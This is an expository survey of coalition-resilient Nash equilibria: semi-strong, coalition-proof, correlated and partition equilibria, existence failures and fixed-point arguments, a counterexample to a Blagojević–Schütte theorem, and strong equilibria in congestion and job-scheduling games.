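Checking every group within every deviating group is laborious. A simpler condition checks only whether any single member would deviate further. A Nash equilibrium is semi-strong if no coalition has a deviation that benefits all its members and is itself a Nash equilibrium of their reduced game. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, credit this condition to Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Congestion games with failures*. But Penn and colleagues trace it to Kaplan in 1992 and to Milgrom and Roberts, who called such equilibria "strongly coalition-proof".

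| Equilibrium | A deviation that benefits every member counts |
|---|---|
| Strong | always |
| Near-strong (Shinohara's weaker test) | if no member gains by going back alone to her old strategy |
| Semi-strong | if no member gains by any further change of her own |
| Coalition-proof | if no smaller group within the coalition has a further credible deviation |

Every deviation that counts in one row also counts in the row above it, so every strong equilibrium is near-strong, every near-strong equilibrium is semi-strong, and every semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof. The semi-strong and coalition-proof tests give the same result for deviations by pairs, because the only smaller groups within a pair are single players, but their results can differ when three or more players deviate.

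In Halpern's three-player game, everyone gets 0 if all three pick 1, and nobody can gain by switching alone. If all three switched to 0, each would get 1. Everyone picking 0 is also a Nash equilibrium, so everyone picking 1 is not semi-strong. It is coalition-proof, however, because after a switch to 0, two of the three would go back to picking 1 and get 2 each. The semi-strong condition thus has a milder form of the fault that critics found in strong equilibrium, since it can reject an outcome over an agreement that two players would break.

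Geffner and Tennenholtz illustrate semi-strong equilibrium with three pirates who have 300 coins to share. Each pirate cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they take 150 coins each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise each pirate gets 100. Everyone cooperating is a Nash equilibrium but not a semi-strong one, because two pirates gain by defecting together and neither then wants to go back to cooperating. This changes if pirates can also betray. If one pirate betrays, another defects and the third cooperates, the betrayer kills the defector and takes all 300 coins. If two betray and the third cooperates, the betrayers kill each other and the third gets everything. Each of two defectors would now gain by betraying the other, so everyone cooperating becomes a semi-strong equilibrium.

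Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can do this to any Nash equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs by adding suitable actions. When the equilibrium involves no randomising, one extra action per player is enough, which they call reporting:

- If one player reports and somebody else has left the equilibrium, the reporter gets more than any payoff in the original game, and the others who left get less than any original payoff.
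- If one player reports and nobody else has left, the reporter gets the low payoff.
- If several players report, everyone who has left the equilibrium gets the low payoff, including the reporters.

A deviating group whose members all gain cannot include anyone who reports. At least two members must have deviated from the equilibrium, since nobody gains by deviating alone, and either of them would gain more by reporting the other. In a game without private information, the original equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium of the enlarged game. Geffner and Tennenholtz point out that the designer could therefore bluff about the new actions, since players would never use them. The designer can thus obtain semi-strong stability without giving out any rewards, as long as players believe the rewards are available.

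### Correlated agreements

So far, players have randomised independently, if at all. Moreno and Wooders argue that players who can talk can also correlate their choices, so any probability distribution over outcomes should count as a possible agreement. In their model, a mediator draws an outcome and privately recommends to each player her part of it, which she can ignore. A coalition can pool its members' recommendations and replace them with its own joint plan. The test for credible deviations stays the same.

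Their main example is a version of matching pennies. Three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and players 1 and 2 lose one each.

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 chooses the opposite one. Players 1 and 2 can then both switch to player 3's side, which raises their payoffs from −1 to 1, the highest they can get. In the third, each player tosses a coin. All three match a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 expect −½ each. If they both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and expect 0, and neither can then gain by switching alone. So the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, even if players can randomise.

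The game gains such an equilibrium when players 1 and 2 can share a coin. They toss it out of player 3's sight and both choose the side that comes up, while player 3 chooses by tossing her own coin. Each player's expected payoff is 0. Player 3 cannot predict the shared coin, and players 1 and 2 cannot match her more than half the time. No coalition that includes player 3 can benefit all its members, because she wins exactly what the other two lose.

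Correlation can also remove a coalition-proof equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms that each decide whether to enter a market with room for one. If both enter, each gets −2. If one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither enters, both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability ½ and expects −½. If the firms can only randomise independently, this equilibrium is coalition-proof, because in each of the other two equilibria one firm enters for certain and the other gets −1, which is less than −½. But if the firms toss a coin to decide who enters, each expects 0, and neither wants to disobey the result. They can do the same without a coin by each announcing "heads" or "tails" at random at the same moment, with firm 1 entering if the announcements match and firm 2 entering if they differ. Neither firm can change the odds by its own announcement.

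It also matters whether players can talk before or after they hear a mediator's recommendations. In the game of Chicken, both players get 6 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a mediator picks each of the three outcomes in which somebody gives way with probability ⅓, so each player expects 5. Before hearing their recommendations, both players would prefer another equilibrium, with probability ½ on both giving way and ¼ on each of the other two outcomes, because each would then expect 5.25. But once the mediator has told a player not to give way, she expects 7 and will not agree to any change. The original agreement therefore meets Einy and Peleg's 1995 definition, which covers only deviations agreed after the recommendations, but not Moreno and Wooders's.

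A coalition-proof correlated equilibrium always exists in games with two players, but may not exist in games with three. Moreno and Wooders analyse a three-player game from Einy and Peleg in which the player with the lowest payoff can always find a partner for a credible deviation that benefits them both.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games* (2006), add correlation to strong equilibrium but do not test whether deviations are credible. In a correlated strong equilibrium, no coalition can raise every member's expected payoff by using a joint lottery to choose its members' actions. They reason that players who can meet to coordinate their actions can also toss coins together. Deviators cannot see the signals that the original agreement produces, so the condition is weaker than one that lets coalitions react to those signals.

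### Groups fixed in advance

Another way to limit deviations is to specify who can organise them. *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games* (Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2010) divides the players into separate groups, such as families or firms, and considers only deviations by a whole group. An outcome is a partition equilibrium if no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. The condition also has a super strong version. The paper's term "T-strong", where T is the division into groups, is easy to confuse with "t-strong", where t limits a coalition's size.

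Partition equilibrium is just Nash equilibrium when every player is in a group of her own. When all the players form a single group, the super strong partition equilibria are exactly the Pareto-efficient outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are all the outcomes except mutual defection, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

A partition equilibrium therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium. One suspect could gain by abandoning mutual cooperation, but her partner would lose, so this does not count as an improvement for the group. Ignoring such individual deviations makes sense only if members will not act against their own group.

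### Binding contracts and brief deviations

Bernheim and colleagues specify that credibility tests are appropriate only when players cannot make binding agreements. If the Cournot firms could sign an enforceable contract to produce 75 and 28 units, firm 1 could not switch to the 81 units it would prefer. The firms' joint deviation from the equilibrium at (80, 30) would then be credible, and strong equilibrium would be the right test.

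A group deviation can also do lasting damage even if its members would soon abandon it. When the pirates can betray one another, universal cooperation is a semi-strong equilibrium only because two pirates who defected together would each want to cheat the other. This protects the third pirate if the other two think that far ahead. If they trust each other, or don't think of betrayal until the coins are gone, his share drops from 100 to nothing.

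## Why coalition-resilient equilibria rarely exist in general games

Most games have no strong equilibrium, even where binding contracts make it the right test. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but that guarantee fails once pairs of players can deviate together. An outcome must then be efficient for every pair as well as for every player, and a player may belong to several pairs that want her to act differently.

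### Overlapping coalitions

Suppose three players each name one of the other two as a partner. Two players who name each other form a pair, and the third is left alone. Player 1 prefers player 2 to player 3, player 2 prefers player 3 to player 1, and player 3 prefers player 1 to player 2. A player gets 2 with her favourite partner, 1 with the other and 0 alone.

If players 1 and 2 form a pair, player 2 has her second choice and player 3 has nobody, so players 2 and 3 can both gain by naming each other. Player 3 then has her second choice and player 1 has nobody, so players 3 and 1 can both gain by pairing, and after that players 1 and 2 can do the same. If there is no pair, any two players gain by forming one. Therefore, no pure outcome is 2-strong.

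Independent randomising doesn't help. Every player would have to expect exactly 1 to leave no pair with a joint improvement. That requires a pair to form every time, with the partners varying, which independent choices can't achieve. Suppose instead that a shared lottery picks each pair with probability ⅓ and tells the third player to name one of the other two at random. Each player then expects 1. In any deviating pair, one member's favourite partner is the outsider, who names her only half the time, so she cannot expect more than 1. The three players cannot all gain by deviating together either, because their payoffs never total more than 3. The lottery is therefore a correlated strong equilibrium in the sense of Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz.

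Liu and colleagues prove that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no coalition-resilient equilibrium, even if a shared lottery assigns the players' actions. If the lottery ever assigns cooperation to a player, that player gains by always defecting. This leaves only mutual defection, which the pair would abandon because both gain by cooperating. They trace such failures to players who belong to several coalitions with incompatible aims. Here each player belongs to two, herself alone and the pair.

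### Where the fixed-point argument stops

Nash's theorem also has a proof based on best replies. For any profile $x$, take each player's set of best replies to the others' strategies in $x$. Choosing one reply from each set gives a new profile, and $x$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is one of the profiles that can arise in this way. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an extension of Brouwer's to maps whose values are sets, guarantees such an $x$ if these sets are non-empty and convex and have no sudden jumps. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its points.)

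Blagojević and Schütte extend Nash's best-reply construction to coalitions. They define a coalition's joint best reply as a joint strategy that gives every member the highest payoff the coalition could give that member. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players have no joint best reply, because each gets the highest payoff by defecting while the other cooperates. This problem doesn't arise in Nash's proof, because a single player in a finite game always has a best reply to the other players' fixed strategies.

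Overlap between coalitions causes another difficulty. With three players, the pair {1, 2} may have a joint best reply that uses one strategy for player 1, while the pair {1, 3} has one that uses a different strategy for her, so the two replies cannot be combined into a single profile. An equilibrium has to be a fixed point of all the coalitions' maps at once, and Kakutani's theorem does not guarantee that several maps share a fixed point.

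Blagojević and Schütte also try to replace these maps with a single function,

$$V_k(x) = \max_{|S|=k}\ \max_{i \in S}\ \max_{y_S}\ \big[u_i(y_S, x_{-S}) - u_i(x)\big].$$

This is the largest gain that any coalition of $k$ players could give one of its members, and it is zero exactly at a strictly $k$-resilient equilibrium. The standard single-player version sums the players' gains instead. If each gain is concave, so is their sum, and the deviations that maximise it form a convex set. The largest of several concave functions need not be concave, so the set of maximising deviations may be disconnected, and Kakutani's theorem no longer applies.

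Aumann's weaker condition doesn't require a joint best reply, but conflicts between coalitions still get in the way. Laraki (2014), in *Coalitional Nash Equilibria*, fixes a list of coalitions that may deviate and gives a condition under which an equilibrium exists. Start from any profile and take deviations by permitted coalitions that each raise every member's payoff by at least some fixed positive amount. The starting profile must not be a weighted average of the profiles that result. If this holds everywhere, the strategy sets are compact and convex, and payoffs are continuous, then some profile withstands all the permitted coalitions. (A set in ordinary finite-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary.)

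The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what the condition excludes. If each player cooperates with probability ½, each expects 0.45. Three deviations are profitable:

- Player 1 defects for certain and gains 0.15.
- Player 2 defects for certain and gains 0.15.
- Both cooperate for certain and each gains 0.15.

The two players' probabilities of cooperating become (0, ½), (½, 0) and (1, 1). These average to (½, ½), where the players started, so the deviations cancel out and Laraki's condition fails.

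When only single players may deviate, the condition reduces to quasi-concavity, the usual assumption for Nash equilibrium. A payoff is quasi-concave in a player's own strategy if an average of two strategies is never worse for her than the worse of the two. When every coalition may deviate, Laraki relates the condition to balancedness, which Ichiishi used to prove that strong equilibria exist.

### Mixed strategies and the straight line

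The equilibrium that Nash's theorem guarantees is often one in which players randomise. In two-player games, such an equilibrium is almost never strong. Braggion and colleagues plot each outcome as a point whose coordinates are the two players' payoffs. They prove that if players randomise in a strong equilibrium, all the outcomes that can occur lie on one straight line, which slopes downwards or is horizontal or vertical. If the line slopes downwards, the players' interests are directly opposed, and rescaling one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum when restricted to the actions they might play. If it is horizontal or vertical, one player gets the same payoff from all these outcomes.

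When both players randomise, the argument goes roughly as follows. Subtract constants from the payoffs so that each player's equilibrium payoff is 0.

1. Player 1 randomises, so each action she uses gives her 0 against player 2's mixture.
2. Each of these actions must also give player 2 exactly 0. If one gave him more, she could switch to it at no cost, and he could adjust his mixture slightly so that she gained too. (He couldn't if her payoff from that action never varied, which leads to the vertical line.) None can give him less, because they average 0.
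3. For each of player 1's actions, the possible payoff pairs therefore average (0, 0). If they did not lie on a line through (0, 0), that point would be inside the polygon they form, and player 2 could change his mixture to give both players more than 0. The line cannot slope upwards for the same reason.
4. The same holds for each of player 2's actions, and a further argument shows that all these lines coincide.

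Two-player matching pennies satisfies the condition. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if their coins match and loses one if they differ, so the payoff pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie on a downward-sloping line. The equilibrium, in which each player plays heads half the time, is strong because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

This changes if player 1 gets 1.2 instead of 1 when both play heads and everything else stays the same. The point (1.2, −1) is not on the line through the other two payoff points. The only Nash equilibrium has player 1 playing heads half the time and player 2 playing heads with probability 10/21, which gives them about 0.048 and 0. If player 1 instead always plays heads and player 2 plays heads 49% of the time, they get 0.078 and 0.02. Both gain, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

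Any bonus, however small, has the same effect. Braggion and colleagues conclude that two-player games with a strong equilibrium in which at least one player randomises have measure zero, meaning that such a game has probability zero of arising if payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Games with a pure strong equilibrium do not have measure zero. For example, the two friends would still have a strong equilibrium at the amusement park if their payoffs there were 4.9 and 5.1 instead of 5 each.

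### More than two players

With more players, it is enough to consider deviations by pairs. Braggion and colleagues prove that games with a 2-strong equilibrium in which somebody randomises also have measure zero. Pradeep Dubey had already shown, in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (1986), that strong equilibria are pure except in such special games. He allowed more general payoff functions, but his result requires equilibria to withstand deviations by coalitions of every size, not just pairs.

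A game with three players and two actions each illustrates the reason. Suppose player 3 randomises in equilibrium. Her two actions must then give her the same expected payoff and, apart from degenerate cases, must also give player 1 the same expected payoff. Otherwise she could favour player 1 without lowering her own payoff, and a small further adjustment would let both gain. The same holds for player 2. This gives three equations, one for each player's payoff, in only two unknowns, the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose their first actions. Such a system has a solution only for special payoffs.

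The straight-line result doesn't extend to three players. In an example from Braggion and colleagues, three players each choose one of two sides:

- If all three match, player 1 gets 2.
- If player 2 is the odd one out, player 2 gets 2.
- If player 1 is the odd one out, player 3 gets 2.
- If player 3 is the odd one out, nobody gets anything.

All other payoffs are 0. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player expects ½, and no coalition can do better if its members randomise independently. The equilibrium is even super strong, although a quarter of the time nobody gets anything. If all three could coordinate through a shared lottery, they could avoid that outcome and expect ⅔ each. Braggion and colleagues say that small changes to the payoffs leave the example intact, but by their own theorem, almost every small change produces a game with no mixed 2-strong equilibrium.

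The theorem also helps estimate how rare 2-strong equilibria are in games without special structure. Suppose an even number $n$ of players have two actions each, and every payoff is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. A given pure outcome is a Nash equilibrium with probability $2^{-n}$, because each player prefers it to their one alternative with probability $1/2$. There are $2^n$ pure outcomes, so on average one of them is a Nash equilibrium.

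If two players switch together from such an equilibrium, each gets a newly drawn payoff. This beats the player's equilibrium payoff, the better of two earlier draws, with probability ⅓, so both gain with probability 1/9. If the players are divided into $n/2$ separate pairs, the chance that no pair can gain this way is $(8/9)^{n/2}$. The average number of pure 2-strong equilibria is at most this, which is less than 0.003 for 100 players. Mixed 2-strong equilibria have probability zero, so fewer than three in a thousand such games have any 2-strong equilibrium, though every such game has a Nash equilibrium.

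The estimate depends on the payoffs being unrelated. If players share interests, as the two friends do, a strong equilibrium is much more likely.

### Conditions that guarantee a strong equilibrium

Rabia Nessah and Guoqiang Tian, in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria* (2014), prove that a game has a strong equilibrium under three conditions:

- Each player's strategy set is compact and convex.
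- Payoffs are continuous and concave.
- The game has the "coalition consistency" property.

Coalition consistency concerns weighted totals of payoffs. It requires a fixed set of weights $w^S_i$ for the members of each coalition $S$. For every profile $x$ there must be a single profile $z$ such that, for every coalition $S$ at once, the members' part $z_S$ maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} w^S_i\, u_i(z_S, x_{-S}).$$

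The theorem then gives a profile that is its own $z$. No coalition can raise its weighted total at this profile, so no coalition can make all its members better off.

Suppose two players choose efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between some minimum and 2. Effort costs a player its square and benefits only the other player, so the payoffs are

$$u_1 = x_2 - x_1^2, \qquad u_2 = x_1 - x_2^2.$$

Acting alone, each player chooses the minimum. If there were no minimum or maximum, the pair's weighted total would be highest at

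$$x_1 = \frac{w_2}{2w_1}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{w_1}{2w_2}.$$

Coalition consistency requires the pair's best choice to be the two minimums, so neither of these values can be above the corresponding minimum. The product of these values is always ¼, so suitable weights exist exactly when the product of the minimums is at least ¼.

If the minimum efforts are ⅓ and ¾, their product is exactly ¼ and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 work, so the two minimums are a strong equilibrium. If both minimums are ⅓, no weights work. Each player then gets about 0.22 at (⅓, ⅓) but would get 0.25 if both raised their effort to ½, so (⅓, ⅓) is not a strong equilibrium.

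In this example the theorem applies only where the rules force the players to make so much effort that the pair has nothing left to gain. More generally, coalition consistency assumes that the coalitions' aims are compatible, and in most games they are not. The condition is useful because one can sometimes check it without already knowing the equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails it because each player alone would choose to defect, but no weights make mutual defection best for the pair.

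*Variational inequalities, Ky Fan minimax inequality, and strong nash equilibria* extends the theorem to generalized games, in which one player's choice can limit the strategies open to another.

### Searching a family of games

Blagojević and Schütte instead take a continuous family of games and try to show that at least one game in the family has a $k$-lateral equilibrium, their name for the strictly $k$-resilient kind. Laraki mentions the same strict requirement, calls it "too demanding", and notes that Claude Berge had already defined such an equilibrium for coalitions of all players but one.

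In such a family, each value of a parameter $b$ in a space $B$ gives one game. Player $i$'s strategy set in that game lies in a vector space $V_i(b)$, which changes continuously with $b$. Together, these spaces form a vector bundle, which can be twisted.

The simplest twisted bundle is the Möbius strip, which has one line for each point of a circle. Each line is turned slightly from the one before, so after a full circuit the line has reversed direction. If we choose one point on each line, moving continuously around the circle, a choice that starts above zero ends up below it, so it must pass through zero somewhere. The difference between two such choices also passes through zero, so the two choices must coincide somewhere. On an untwisted cylinder, two choices can stay apart all the way round.

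The Euler class is an algebraic measure of this kind of twisting. If it doesn't vanish, every continuous choice of vectors is zero somewhere. If a high enough power of it doesn't vanish, several continuous choices must coincide at a single point. Blagojević and Schütte apply this to the coalitions' joint best replies. A point where these replies all coincide with the current profile is a $k$-lateral equilibrium.

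Their theorem covers a family in which $B$ is a compact manifold satisfying an orientation condition, the strategy sets are compact and convex, and each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. It states that some game in the family has a $k$-lateral equilibrium if

$$e(V_1)^{\xi(N,k)} \cdots e(V_N)^{\xi(N,k)} \neq 0,$$

where $N$ is the number of players, $e(V_i)$ is the Euler class of player $i$'s bundle, and $\xi(N,k)$ is the number of groups into which the coalitions must be sorted.

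Two coalitions with no members in common can go into the same group, because their best replies concern different players and cannot conflict. In the Kneser graph $K(N,k)$, each node is a coalition of $k$ players, and two nodes are linked if the coalitions share no member. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another, so its coalitions can all go into the same group. The clique covering number $\xi(N,k)$ is the smallest number of cliques that together contain every node.

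With three players and $k = 2$, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} all overlap, so each needs its own group. With four players there are six pairs, but they fit into three groups: {1, 2} with {3, 4}, {1, 3} with {2, 4}, and {1, 4} with {2, 3}. These groups are the rounds of a four-player round-robin tournament.

| Players N | Coalition size k | Coalitions | Groups ξ(N, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
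| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

In Blagojević and Schütte's simplest example, the parameter is a line through the origin of a $(d+1)$-dimensional space, and each player picks a point on a segment of that line. The Euler class condition then becomes $N \cdot \xi(N,k) \le d$. With four players and coalitions of two, $d$ must be at least 12, compared with at least 24 without the grouping.

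In the table, the condition for three players is no harder to meet for $k = 3$ than for $k = 1$, and it is easier than for $k = 2$. Yet every 3-lateral equilibrium is also 2-lateral, so 3-lateral equilibria should be the hardest to find. Blagojević and Schütte say that their criterion reflects the growing rarity of equilibria as $k$ rises, but at $k = N$ the criterion becomes easier to meet.

### Two gaps in the proof

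The proof requires each coalition's set of joint best replies to be non-empty and convex. Blagojević and Schütte never show that it is non-empty. For convexity they rely on a lemma that requires payoffs to be quasi-concave in the coalition's strategies jointly, but the theorem assumes quasi-concavity only in each player's own strategy.

A version of matching pennies shows that these gaps matter. In the family of lines with $d \ge 2$, two players each pick a point between −1 and 1 on the line. Player 1's payoff is $x_1x_2$ and player 2's is $-x_1x_2$. Reversing the direction of the line changes the sign of both numbers but not their product, so the payoffs are well defined throughout the family. Each payoff is linear, and therefore quasi-concave, in the player's own strategy. Since $\xi(2,2) = 1$, the theorem implies that some game in the family has a 2-lateral equilibrium.

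None of these games has a 2-lateral equilibrium. Such an equilibrium would have to give each player the highest available payoff, 1, but the players' payoffs always sum to zero. The theorem is therefore false as stated.

Both gaps appear in this example. Player 1's favourite joint strategies are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but their average, (0, 0), is not a favourite, so the set of Player 1's favourites is not convex. Player 2's favourites are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the players have no favourite in common.

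Joint quasi-concavity would fix only the convexity problem. If one player's payoff is $-x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and the other's is $-(x_1-1)^2 - (x_2-1)^2$, both payoffs are jointly concave, but the first is highest at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1), so no joint reply is best for both. Treating each member's favourite replies as a separate set could repair the argument, since these sets are never empty, but many more sets would then have to share a point. For pairs among three players, there would be six sets instead of three, so the family would need more twisting.

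### Finite games and a production economy

Blagojević and Schütte's application to finite games doesn't depend on the theorem. They take three players with two actions each and write down the inequalities that make one pure outcome a 2-lateral equilibrium. They conclude that such equilibria are "not rare" because infinitely many sets of payoffs satisfy these inequalities.

An infinite number of examples doesn't show that 2-lateral equilibria are common. In a game with three players and two actions each, a pure outcome is a 2-lateral equilibrium only if it is at least as good for each player as the five others she could reach by changing her own action, one other player's action, or both. If payoffs are independent random draws, this holds for each player with probability 1/6, and for all three with probability 1/216. There are eight pure outcomes, so the probability that a game has a pure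 2-lateral equilibrium is at most 8/216, or 1/27. Mixed 2-lateral equilibria exist with probability zero, because every 2-lateral equilibrium is also 2-strong and mixed 2-strong equilibria exist with probability zero.

The other application is an economy with $n$ producers and $m$ consumers. The state decides which inputs and goods are available. Producers choose their inputs, consumers choose what to buy, and the price of each good falls as total demand for it rises. Blagojević and Schütte conclude that the state can give the economy a $k$-lateral equilibrium for any $k$ if there are enough possible inputs and goods.

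This conclusion relies on the false theorem. The argument also assumes that a producer's profit is concave, but profit includes output multiplied by price, and a product of concave functions need not be concave. Suppose output is $x$, demand is $q$ and the price is $1 - q$. Revenue is 1 at $(x, q) = (1, 0)$ and 0 at $(0, 1)$, but only ¼ halfway between them. If revenue were concave, it would be at least ½ there, the average of the two values.

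The model also rules out such equilibria wherever ordinary trade takes place. Suppose a consumer buys a producer's good. If the consumer bought a little less of everything, the price of the good would rise and the producer would earn more. The consumer might well lose, but losses within a coalition do not count under the $k$-lateral condition, so this joint deviation breaks the equilibrium for every $k \ge 2$.

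## Congestion and scheduling games with strong equilibria

Games with random payoffs rarely have a strong equilibrium, but many practical games have far more structure. When drivers choose roads or companies choose machines for their computing jobs, each player's cost depends on who else uses the same road or machine. In several large families of such games, at least one outcome is stable against coalitions of every size.

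Robert Rosenthal introduced the general model, the congestion game, in 1973. It has a set of facilities, such as roads, and each player chooses one of the combinations of facilities available to her. The cost of a facility to each user depends on how many players use it, and a player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the facilities she chooses. Every congestion game has a potential function and therefore a pure Nash equilibrium.

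A congestion game need not have a strong equilibrium. Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, describe two drivers who have the same start and destination and a choice of two roads. Road a costs 0 for a lone driver and 2 each for two. Road b costs 3 for a lone driver and 1 each for two. Road a is better for each driver whatever the other does, so both take it at a cost of 2 each, although the cost would be only 1 each if both took b. This Prisoner's Dilemma arises because sharing raises the cost of one road and lowers the cost of the other, so the existence theorems assume that sharing changes costs in the same direction on every road.

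### Jobs on machines

In a job scheduling game, each player owns one job and chooses a machine to run it on. Her cost is the machine's load, the total processing time of the jobs on it. In *Strong Price of Anarchy*, Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2006) proved that every such game has a strong equilibrium.

Not every Nash equilibrium is strong, however. Suppose three identical machines run six jobs, with processing times 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3.

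| Schedule | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Loads, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 10, 7, 7 |
| After a joint deviation | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 9, 9, 6 |
| Most even | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 8, 8, 8 |

No owner can gain by being the only one to deviate from the first schedule. The owner of a 5, for example, would go from a load of 10 to a load of 12. But if the two 5s swap places with the two 3s, the owners of the 5s go from 10 to 9 and the owners of the 3s go from 7 to 6. All four gain, while the owners of the 4s go from 7 to 9.

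The existence proof compares schedules by their lists of loads, sorted from highest to lowest. One list is smaller than another if it has the lower number at the first place where they differ. This is called lexicographic order, and it puts (9, 9, 6) below (10, 7, 7). Any joint deviation in which every mover gains makes the list smaller:

1. Let $h$ be the highest load on any machine that a mover leaves.
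2. A machine that a mover joins ends with a load below $h$, because she gains and her old load was at most $h$.
3. A machine that nobody joins ends with a load no higher than before.
4. So no load that was at least $h$ rises, and no load that was below $h$ reaches it.
5. At least one machine with load $h$ loses a job and ends below $h$, whether or not another job replaces it. The sorted list is therefore smaller.

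There are finitely many schedules, so at least one has the smallest list. No coalition can deviate from it so that every member gains, so it is $k$-strong for every $k$. The argument also covers machines that run the same job at different speeds. In the example, the smallest list is (8, 8, 8), because the loads always add up to 24 and the highest cannot be below the average of 8.

Players who deviate whenever they can all gain may never reach that schedule. They could not go there directly from (10, 7, 7), because the loads of the owners of the 3s and 4s would rise from 7 to 8. They cannot go there from (9, 9, 6) either. The only smaller lists are (9, 8, 7) and (8, 8, 8), in which every load is at least 7, so the owners of the 3s, whose load is 6, would not take part. If they stay, any job that joins them raises their machine's load to at least 10. Therefore (9, 9, 6) is also a strong equilibrium.

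With two identical machines, every Nash equilibrium is strong. If a coalition of jobs all moved in the same direction and all gained, any one of them would also gain by moving alone, which contradicts Nash equilibrium. If jobs moved in both directions and all gained, machine 2's new load would be below machine 1's old load, and machine 1's new load would be below machine 2's old load. The new loads would then add up to less than the old ones, which is impossible because moving jobs doesn't change the total load.

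With more machines, a Nash equilibrium may not be strong, but *Approximate Strong Equilibrium in Job Scheduling Games* (Feldman and Tamir, 2014) gives a limit on how much a coalition can gain by deviating. On three identical machines, no coalition can cut every member's cost by a factor of more than 5/4. This limit is reached when the machines hold jobs of length {5, 5}, {2, 3} and {2, 3}. If the 5s swap places with the 2s, the cost of each 5 falls from 10 to 8 and the cost of each 2 falls from 5 to 4. On $m$ machines, the factor is at most $2 - 2/(m+1)$. The bound applies to the member who gains least, and other members may gain by an arbitrarily large factor. The cost of a player outside the coalition always less than doubles.

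A simple scheduling rule further limits how much a coalition can gain. Assigning jobs from longest to shortest, each to the machine with the lowest load so far, always produces a Nash equilibrium. On three machines, no coalition can then reduce the load on every member's machine by a factor of more than about 1.11. In the example with six jobs, the rule produces machine loads of (8, 8, 8).

### The lexicographical improvement property

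Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2012), in *Strong equilibria in games with the lexicographical improvement property*, turned the sorted list into a general method. A game has the lexicographical improvement property if each outcome can be assigned a list of non-negative numbers so that whenever a coalition deviates and all its members gain, the sorted list becomes lexicographically smaller. In a finite game with this property, an outcome with the smallest sorted list is a strong equilibrium, and any sequence of such deviations eventually stops at a strong equilibrium.

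Harks and colleagues prove that a finite game has the property exactly when a single function falls with every deviation that benefits all its members. Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone had earlier called such a function a generalized strong potential. To build one from the list $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_q(x)$, raise each entry to a high power and add them up:

$$P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \phi_i(x)^M.$$

If $M$ is large enough, the biggest entries dominate the sum, so it falls whenever the sorted list does. On identical machines, $M = 2$ is enough for Nash equilibrium, because the sum of the squared loads falls whenever a player gains by moving alone. The six jobs show that coalitions can require a larger $M$. When the 5s and 3s change places, the sum of squares stays at 198, but the sum of cubes falls from 1,686 to 1,674.

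The main application is to bottleneck congestion games, in which a player's cost is the highest cost among the facilities she uses, rather than their total. In data networks, for example, the slowest link usually determines how fast a stream of data gets through. Harks and colleagues assume only that a facility's cost depends on which players use it and never falls when another player joins them. They prove that every bottleneck congestion game has the lexicographical improvement property, where the list consists of the players' own costs.

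The reason is similar to the one for machines. Suppose a coalition deviates and an outsider's cost rises. Her new cost is the cost of a single facility, which some member of the coalition must have started using. That member's new cost is at least as high as the outsider's, but lower than the member's own cost before the deviation. So any outsider's cost that rises stays below the highest cost that any member had before the deviation. This argument fails when a player's cost is the total over all her facilities, because the outsider may also use facilities that the coalition member does not.

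The outcome with the smallest list of costs is also strictly Pareto efficient, but other strong equilibria may not be. Harks and colleagues describe a network in which two players have costs of 0 and 1 in one strong equilibrium and 1 each in another.

These results extend to players who can divide their traffic among several routes, provided that the facilities' costs are continuous. Harks and colleagues use a list of pairs of numbers that changes continuously, because Kakutani's theorem does not help when a player's cost can jump. If she sends even a tiny amount of traffic over a high-cost link, the link's full cost counts toward hers, but if she sends none, it does not count.

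### One road or several

In an ordinary congestion game, existence depends on which combinations of facilities the players can choose. The simplest case is that each player chooses one facility and costs rise (or stay the same) with the number of users. Holzman and Law-Yone observed in 1997 that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is strong. Suppose a coalition deviates from one:

- If some facility ends up with more users than before, at least one member has joined it. She pays at least what she would have paid by joining alone, so she does not gain.
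- If every facility keeps the same number of users, the members have only exchanged places. Their total cost is unchanged, so they cannot all gain.

This argument does not apply to the scheduling example because the jobs there differ in size. Machine 2's load rises when a job of size 5 replaces one of size 3, but the owner of the size-5 job still has a lower load on her machine than if she had joined the jobs of sizes 3 and 4.

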